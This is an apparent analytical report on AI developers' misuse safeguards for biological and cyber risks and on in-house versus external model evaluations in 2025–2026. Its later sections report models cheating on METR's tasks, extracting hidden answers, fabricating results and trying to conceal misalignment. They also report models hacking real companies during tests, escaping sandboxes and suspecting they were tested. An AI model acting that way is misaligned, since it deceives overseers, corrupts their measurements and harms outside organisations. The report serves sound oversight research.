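In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), then its name for a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. The company had not established that the model needed them. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not rule out the need and wanted practice before the protections became essential. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new classifiers at first guarded only against biological ones. According to the same paper, the new safeguards were not meant to address misuse unrelated to these four kinds of weapons, so requests for help with fraud or hacking stayed under existing measures.

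OpenAI took a similar step two months later, on 17 July. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a remote computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a first for any of its models, but admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that the model scored about the same as earlier ones on tests of dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI did not think it might be High in cyberattack or AI research. The more important change was that OpenAI's case for release rested, for the first time, on its safeguards as well as on the model's limited abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes the same precaution for the company's next main model.

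At Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, comparable steps for cyberattack came later.

| Company | Stronger safeguards for biology | Comparable step for cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | By June 2026, with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Meta | April 2026, with Muse Spark | July 2026, with Muse Spark 1.1 |

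The pattern is weaker at Google DeepMind. Its framework treats weapons, cyberattack and manipulation the same way on security but calls for earlier action only on weapons.

Anthropic has since replaced its ASL-3 threshold for weapons with two levels. A model has CB-1 abilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It has CB-2 abilities if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of either kind. Anthropic treats its recent models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, as CB-1 and has not yet judged any model to be CB-2.

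### The layers of a safeguard

When a user asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus, the first safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests or answer only in general terms. Classifiers then check the question and the answer. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly harmless, and possibly legitimate but related to the threat. The third kind is the hardest to classify, because a scientist working on a vaccine and a person who wants a weapon may ask some of the same questions.

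Anthropic's biosecurity advisers told the company that AI would contribute to biological weapons mainly through long processes that require many conversations. Anthropic therefore focuses on preventing people from getting long chains of detailed help, and does not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. This makes the task more manageable, since a single answer given by mistake rarely matters much.

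Slower systems review conversations afterwards. They can't block an answer, but they can use more computing power and find attempts that the faster classifiers missed. Investigators can then close accounts, and engineers can retrain the classifiers, which Anthropic expects to take days or weeks. The company also looks for weaknesses by paying outsiders to report them and watching public forums and black markets. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a similar list from OpenAI, which includes automated monitors that reason about a conversation before deciding whether it is dangerous.

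Vetted access lets people do legitimate work that the classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic checks that an organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past. It can then exempt the organisation from some classifiers while continuing to monitor its use. OpenAI planned a similar programme for ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's approach but asked how the company would vet researchers and how quickly it would notice a malicious one.

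Layers of safeguards help only if they are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover its exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and lowered an assessment it had made in February. This was a management failure that a more accurate classifier would not have prevented.

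### What the safeguards cost

The extra computing these safeguards need has fallen from almost 25% in Anthropic's first research version to about 1% in the later design described above, which refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic called the extra computing for its 2025 launch "moderate".

The burden on users depends on how much the company blocks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, an older and less capable model answered it instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad.

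In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these substitutions by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. But the percentage doesn't measure how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks, and Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Anthropic admitted that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

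### Why a narrow subject is easier to guard

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages, or 950, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged messages are harmful, because harmless messages are so much more common. OpenAI's search for users at risk of suicide has the same problem.

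Now suppose that all 1,000 harmful messages concern advanced biology, and that a quick first check can separate the 20,000 messages on that subject from the rest. The classifier then needs to examine only those 20,000.

| What the classifier examines | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Harmful messages caught | Harmful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 messages | 9,990 (1%) | 950 | 9% |
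| 20,000 biology messages | 190 (1%) | 950 | 83% |
| 20,000 biology messages, with more mistakes | 1,900 (10%) | 950 | 33% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second, because a harmless question about viruses looks more like a dangerous one than a recipe request does. Even so, the company has far fewer flags to review and inconveniences far fewer people.

Unlike dangerous biology, fraud can't be identified by subject alone, because a message that asks someone to confirm a payment could come from a bank or a thief. A fraud classifier would have to examine ordinary business writing, which is much of what the developer's customers pay for. The developer would also have to define fraud for thousands of situations, whereas biologists can draw up a fairly short list of the most dangerous work in their field.

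A narrow subject makes a classifier's mistakes tolerable, but most of its flags can still be wrong. Real attempts to make biological weapons are surely much rarer than one message in a thousand. If only ten of the million messages were harmful, the classifier in the second row would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 200 others, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged requests for help with weapons and wrongly refused very few people. The June 2026 version, used with Fable 5, flagged most biology topics and wrongly refused students, patients and doctors. A classifier that covered every kind of misuse this broadly would make the chatbot close to useless.

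### Six reasons for the concentration

The clearest threat-model reasons for this focus are that the harm from a biological attack could be severe and irreversible. Stealing from a thousand bank accounts does great harm, but the banks can close the accounts and return some of the money, whereas a contagious disease may spread long after the attacker has lost control of it. Anthropic justifies its broad blocking by the possibility of a catastrophe, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

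Developers also focus on biological weapons in their threat models because the expertise is scarce, so an AI model could make more difference. Most people who might want a biological weapon don't know how to make one, and the few specialists are hard to recruit. Writing a convincing scam takes much less skill, so a model mainly saves the scammer time. But expertise is only one barrier. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, produce and test the agent, and release it. She therefore wants governments and companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect misuse early and prepare to respond to attacks, as well as control information.

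Expert agreement is harder to classify. Advice from biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio, among others, shaped Anthropic's view of the threat, but their agreement also makes a safeguard easier to defend to a board, a regulator or an annoyed customer. Experts agree less about how much AI adds to the danger. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher criticises two biologists with AI expertise, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, for dismissing the risk. The researcher takes a middle position, arguing that AI tools can help moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones or replace the supplies that a laboratory needs.

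How easily a threat can be tested has little to do with how dangerous it is. Biology has questions with right answers, and a company can compare its model's scores with those of specialists. In one test of practical virology, experts averaged 22%, while Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 version of Anthropic's restricted model, scored 58%. No similar test can show how much a chatbot has weakened a student's ability to think independently.

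A score on a virology test is still a poor measure of the threat. RAND warns that the risk of a whole attack is very hard to test, so researchers have to rely on limited tests of its parts. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it doubts that designs with good scores would work in a laboratory. Companies may therefore have chosen biology partly because they could measure something there, even if it didn't quite capture the threat.

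Government concern about biological weapons gives companies a reason to build safeguards, whatever they believe about the risk. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and plans to offer it trusted access to its models. Companies may support the lab because they fear biological weapons, want good relations with a government, or both. Governments' concern probably comes partly from the companies' own warnings, so it is not an independent reason to act.

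The most plausible explanation for Anthropic's broad block on biology work in Fable 5 is that fear of a catastrophe ruled out a release without safeguards, and commercial pressure favoured a crude safeguard over a delay. The company says that AI could do the most good in biology and medicine, yet it blocked professional researchers from using its best public model for that work. A company that cared only about usefulness would have protected these customers first. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so the broad block let it sell the model to everyone else sooner.

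### Novices in a laboratory

Developers introduced the 2025 safeguards because they worried that AI could enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

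This result seriously weakens the claim that the models of that time gave novices a great deal of practical help. It came about nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and it makes both that decision and OpenAI's High designation look more cautious than they did at the time. However, neither company had claimed to know that its model crossed the threshold.

The trial can't rule out a smaller effect. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and the percentages amount to about four people with AI and five without, so one person more or fewer would have changed the comparison considerably. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

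The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. Novices in a supervised laboratory differ from a group that has years to practise and can recruit someone with experience.

Results were very different when Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who still lacks the skill to carry it out. The contrast suggests that a company relying on written tests will overestimate what a novice can do.

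### From novices to specialists

Anthropic's later assessments cover trained scientists in more detail. For its June 2026 *System Card* on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company paired biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked them to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. The teams finished the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

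Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a slightly different result from the same exercise with the next version. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five or six teams each time, the change could easily be chance. Neither exercise required teams to make their written plans work in a laboratory.

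Experts who tried to design dangerous scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The testers also found that the model invented quantities, made large errors of scale and tended to reassure users about practical obstacles. People without the relevant expertise were less likely to notice these mistakes.

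In June Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It added the broad biology classifiers because it thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it again decided that its newest model did not reach CB-2, but kept the extra restrictions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the public evidence depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work.

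ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic's earlier threshold referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet, and Anthropic's own description of what Mythos 5 could do for expert teams seems closer to the old wording. The CB-2 label made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic applied stronger safeguards without it.

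The evidence therefore supports the 2026 safeguards better than those of 2025, but for a different kind of user. Vetting is harder when the most capable misusers are trained scientists, who may have real employers and plausible projects. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported a case of this kind in September. War on the Rocks mentions five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that the worry has some basis in fact, but they don't establish that anyone intended to build a weapon or that Claude made a decisive difference.

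Safeguards on a hosted model also do little to stop people who can use another model. RAND tested several downloadable models and found that their biological abilities were close to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. If a downloadable model gives nearly the same help, a better classifier on Claude mostly leads a determined attacker to use that model instead. Classifiers protect most when the best hosted models are well ahead of downloadable ones, which is also when vetted biologists have the most to gain from using the hosted models.

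### What critics say gets less attention

Critics can find evidence for their case in Anthropic's own reports. In June the company found that its new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement on child safety. It addressed most of these problems by changing its chatbot app's instructions to the model, and planned to improve later models through training. For biology, by contrast, it had built new classifiers, a substitute model and a vetting programme.

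These instructions are a weaker protection, because a business that builds its own app on Claude can write different ones. In September the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent versions did, and the app's instructions again improved its behaviour.

Besides biology, chemistry and cyberattack, Fable 5's new classifiers cover attempts to copy the model's abilities and work on building rival frontier models. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers whose safeguards are weaker. But it also has a commercial interest in blocking such work, and a critic could fairly ask why Anthropic built a dedicated classifier for competitors' engineering but addressed the problems with self-harm through new instructions.

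Misuse safeguards concentrate on biological weapons partly because blocking is poorly suited to some other harms. A person who mentions suicide usually needs a careful reply, and sending the conversation to a less capable model might make that reply worse. Written instructions to the model can be a sensible remedy, and they take effect quickly. This explanation is much less convincing for requests that nobody should fulfil, such as those for sexual material involving children, which developers already have good reasons to block.

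The other defence is that companies guard against everyday harms through measures outside their frontier frameworks, as Meta does. This may well be true, but companies publish much less about those measures. Anthropic defines exactly what counts as a dangerous level of help with a pathogen, but it is hard to find an equally exact standard for how much emotional dependence a chatbot may cause. Strauss and colleagues' complaint about neglected harms applies to these thresholds as well as to research papers.

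### Cyberattack catches up

In 2026 companies began to restrict help with cyberattacks about as strictly as help with biology. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattack, again as a precaution. In September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack, one level above its 2025 designation for biology. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

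Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its classifiers passed most cyber requests to an older model, so it performed about as well as that model on cyber tests. Anthropic took these steps even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack.

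These restrictions also hindered harmless users. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that safety classifiers interrupted 42% of one benchmark's tasks for Fable 5 but only 5% for Opus 5, a less restricted model released the following month. He saw little change in resistance to attacks and wondered why Anthropic could not apply the same improvement to Fable. Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless requests, though it lets users look for weaknesses in source code.

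The record of harm is much longer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and tried to extort a ransom. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people, so the argument from scarce expertise applies to cyberattacks too.

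None of the cyber misuse involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to their safeguards and may be right, but Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended. The attackers used Anthropic models with less strict safeguards, and many of their individual steps resembled ordinary programming.

Cyberattacks also differ from biological attacks because defenders can use the same AI abilities almost at once. If a model finds a weakness in a program, the program's owner may be able to repair it the same week, while a vaccine takes much longer. Withholding abilities is more attractive in biology because a defence may arrive too late. Anthropic therefore uses Mythos 5.1 to power a security product for all its large business customers, but restricts the model's most sensitive biological abilities to vetted scientists.

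Access limits for cyberattack are now about as strict as those for biology, and cyberattack has caused far more documented harm. Both companies withheld abilities that many customers would have paid for, so the spread of strong safeguards to a second domain fits the threat-model view. The limits on Mythos and Astra do much less to prevent the scams, surveillance and influence operations that Anthropic describes in the same report. Many of these need only fluent writing and ordinary software, which less restricted models already provide.

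## In-house evaluation teams and external evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI decide on restrictions like these after testing what their models can do. Their own staff do most of the testing, and outside organizations do the rest. By December 2026, both companies had agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. Developers differ in how much they rely on outsiders, and the reasons may help explain their overall mix of safety work.

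### What an evaluation needs

To find out whether a new model could take over a company's AI research, testers begin with a threat scenario, such as the model speeding up research so much that people can no longer check the results. They write tasks that represent parts of this scenario, such as repairing faulty training code. They then need to give the model the tools a real user would give it, and to use a version without its usual refusals, because they might otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. They also need a human baseline, which measures how long skilled people take over the same tasks, and a threshold, the result at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards.

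Outsiders can supply the scenario, the tasks and the baseline, sometimes better than the developer's own staff. The non-profit SecureBio helped write several automated biology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, some of them with Deloitte, according to the online digest *SecureBio*. But only the developer can supply a version of an unreleased model that doesn't refuse requests, and it often has to help with the tools too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that can write and run programs may fail such a test only because the test gave it no way to do so.

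The pass threshold is the hardest part of an evaluation to hand over to external evaluators, because it determines what the company must do next. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it again gave teams 16 hours for a biology exercise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the Opus 5.5 test, but no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know what result would have reached it.

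Even a clear pass mark is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on an Anthropic paper that criticises single-question tests. A model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer in each reply will pass 99% of such tests, but over a conversation of 20 replies it has about an 18% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, if the replies are independent. Anthropic therefore fails a model that answers inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. The paper also warns that AI judges can miss harmful information and can be biased towards models made by their own developer, which is a particular problem when a company uses one of its models to grade another.

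### Who does the testing

The table combines system cards with evaluators' accounts and press reports. A dash marks a detail that these sources do not give.

| Developer | Inside testers | Outside testers | Timing and access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and other evaluation staff, with review by a stress-testing team | UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design; SecureBio on weapons | Before release; six METR staff also have access similar to employees' | METR without approval, subject to redactions; SecureBio only with approval |
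| OpenAI | Separate groups for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, and US and UK government institutes | Before release; embedded work during training and internal use | Depends on the agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Automated tests and specialist red teams | METR, in a 2026 pilot | Internal models and their reasoning, over one month | METR, but Google approved the non-public evidence |
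| Meta | A team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment | Apollo Research, Irregular, and METR in the same pilot | Internal models and their reasoning in the pilot | METR, but Meta approved the non-public evidence |
| xAI | No meaningful safety team found by the Future of Life Institute | METR has received model access | – | – |

The UK institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. OpenAI reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had also given outside testers early versions of its o3 model, along with the candidates for release.

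Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve non-public evidence for the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

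xAI did not take part. In December 2025 its framework also lacked two elements that METR found in the other four companies' frameworks: a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing. xAI has since published a new framework.

### The case for testing in-house

Employees can test a model many times during training, without negotiating access or sending secrets outside the company. If they find a weakness, their colleagues can change the training or the safeguards before release. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024) describes an employee on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team launching a thousand copies of a model to attack simulated targets. His team ran thousands of tests in one month. External evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before release have much less time to find problems, and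 the company has less time to fix them.

The main objection to in-house evaluation is that a company has an interest in passing its own tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints, companies could easily convince themselves to cut tests short to keep up with rivals.

Anthropic has tried to guard against this by having some employees check the work of others. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes how one team tested the model's abilities, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the findings, and the results went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive still had the final say. By then, Anthropic could no longer use its usual methods to rule out a higher level of ability in AI research, so it relied on a survey of employees. Employees may know better than anyone how useful a model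 is, but they have a stake in releasing it.

### What outsiders add, and what they miss

Outside evaluators can bring skills that a developer lacks. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of how such partnerships improve the company's products.

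External evaluators can also object in public. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as agreed, and promised another review if other changes affected its opinion. A similar promise from an employee would reassure the public much less.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information about it. This often leaves them unable to judge the model well. A short test by a respected body could therefore make a model look safer than the evidence justifies. The European Union's Code of Practice calls on companies to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

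Giving outsiders more access increases the risk of leaks. METR reduces this risk by sorting confidential information into six levels and limiting who can discuss each level (METR, 2026). Such measures can't eliminate the risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

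External evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens to run their models. It also needs developers' permission to see unreleased models. This dependence could make an evaluator reluctant to offend a developer, even without payment.

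### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced on 26 June 2026, shows how much an outsider can learn in an ordinary pre-release test. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought, instructions for OpenAI's coding tools, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

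METR brought its own tasks and human baselines. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test contains more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR measures how often a model completes tasks of different lengths, then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

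Sol cheated so often that this estimate became unreliable. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

An invented example shows why the scoring matters. A model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly four times, failing three times and cheating three times. The table shows this example beside METR's estimates for Sol.

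| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the example, the task would seem longer than the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but shorter under either of the other methods. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether a model will do the work properly. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so that estimate could be anywhere from 13 hours to more than five years of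 full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself supplied.

R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card also acknowledged cases in which the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR added a comparison with other companies' models, showed how much a widely cited measure depended on one scoring rule, and gave a separate opinion on OpenAI's threshold.

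Perhaps its most useful contribution was explaining how to interpret the misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults were so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported cases of Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said that ruling out such concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

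OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, and understood the review was only meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on such information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When tests reached real companies

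Some evaluations in 2026 caused the kind of harm they were meant to help prevent. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test conducted by Irregular, a security start-up. Meta said a misconfiguration had allowed the model to reach the internet.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists two similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

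KTVU names Irregular only in the Meta case, so its list can't show whether outsourced tests are more dangerous than in-house ones. The Meta case does show that hiring specialists doesn't guarantee safe testing. The contractor may know more about cybersecurity, while the developer knows more about its model, and each may assume the other has checked the internet connection. The developer remains responsible for a model it has handed over and needs to make sure someone monitors the test live.

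A shared contractor could also repeat a mistake at several companies. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI named Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among its outside testers. Using the same contractor makes models easier to compare, but one faulty test environment could expose all of them to the internet.

These cases also show that "external" can mean two different things. A contractor that runs a test for a developer in effect adds to the developer's staff. An evaluator such as METR also judges whether the developer's conclusions are sound. Meta could hire more contractors like Irregular without giving any of them the right to publish an unwelcome judgement.

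Anthropic responded partly with more in-house testing. It placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

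The company has also become more open about less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude getting round data restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website, among other actions. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, so outsiders must rely largely on its judgement.

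### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside a company for long periods and could examine its training, safeguards and conduct as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay, but gives no details of evaluators at either company.

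Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

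Anthropic has three tiers of external evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the second receive more information and don't need approval. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic was also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

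Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unexamined. The arrangement also differs from bank supervision because a bank can't choose its regulator.

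In a separate investigation, METR used deep access to Anthropic to estimate how quickly the company was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had less reason than the company to take such answers at face value, treated them as very weak evidence.

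Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

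The redactions matter because the findings bear on one of Anthropic's thresholds. In September, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's access let it challenge Anthropic's view, but readers outside the company can't see enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

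OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

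On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded programme, with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff or time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months | Contact only with approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards | – | One training run at first |
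| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on internal-only models |
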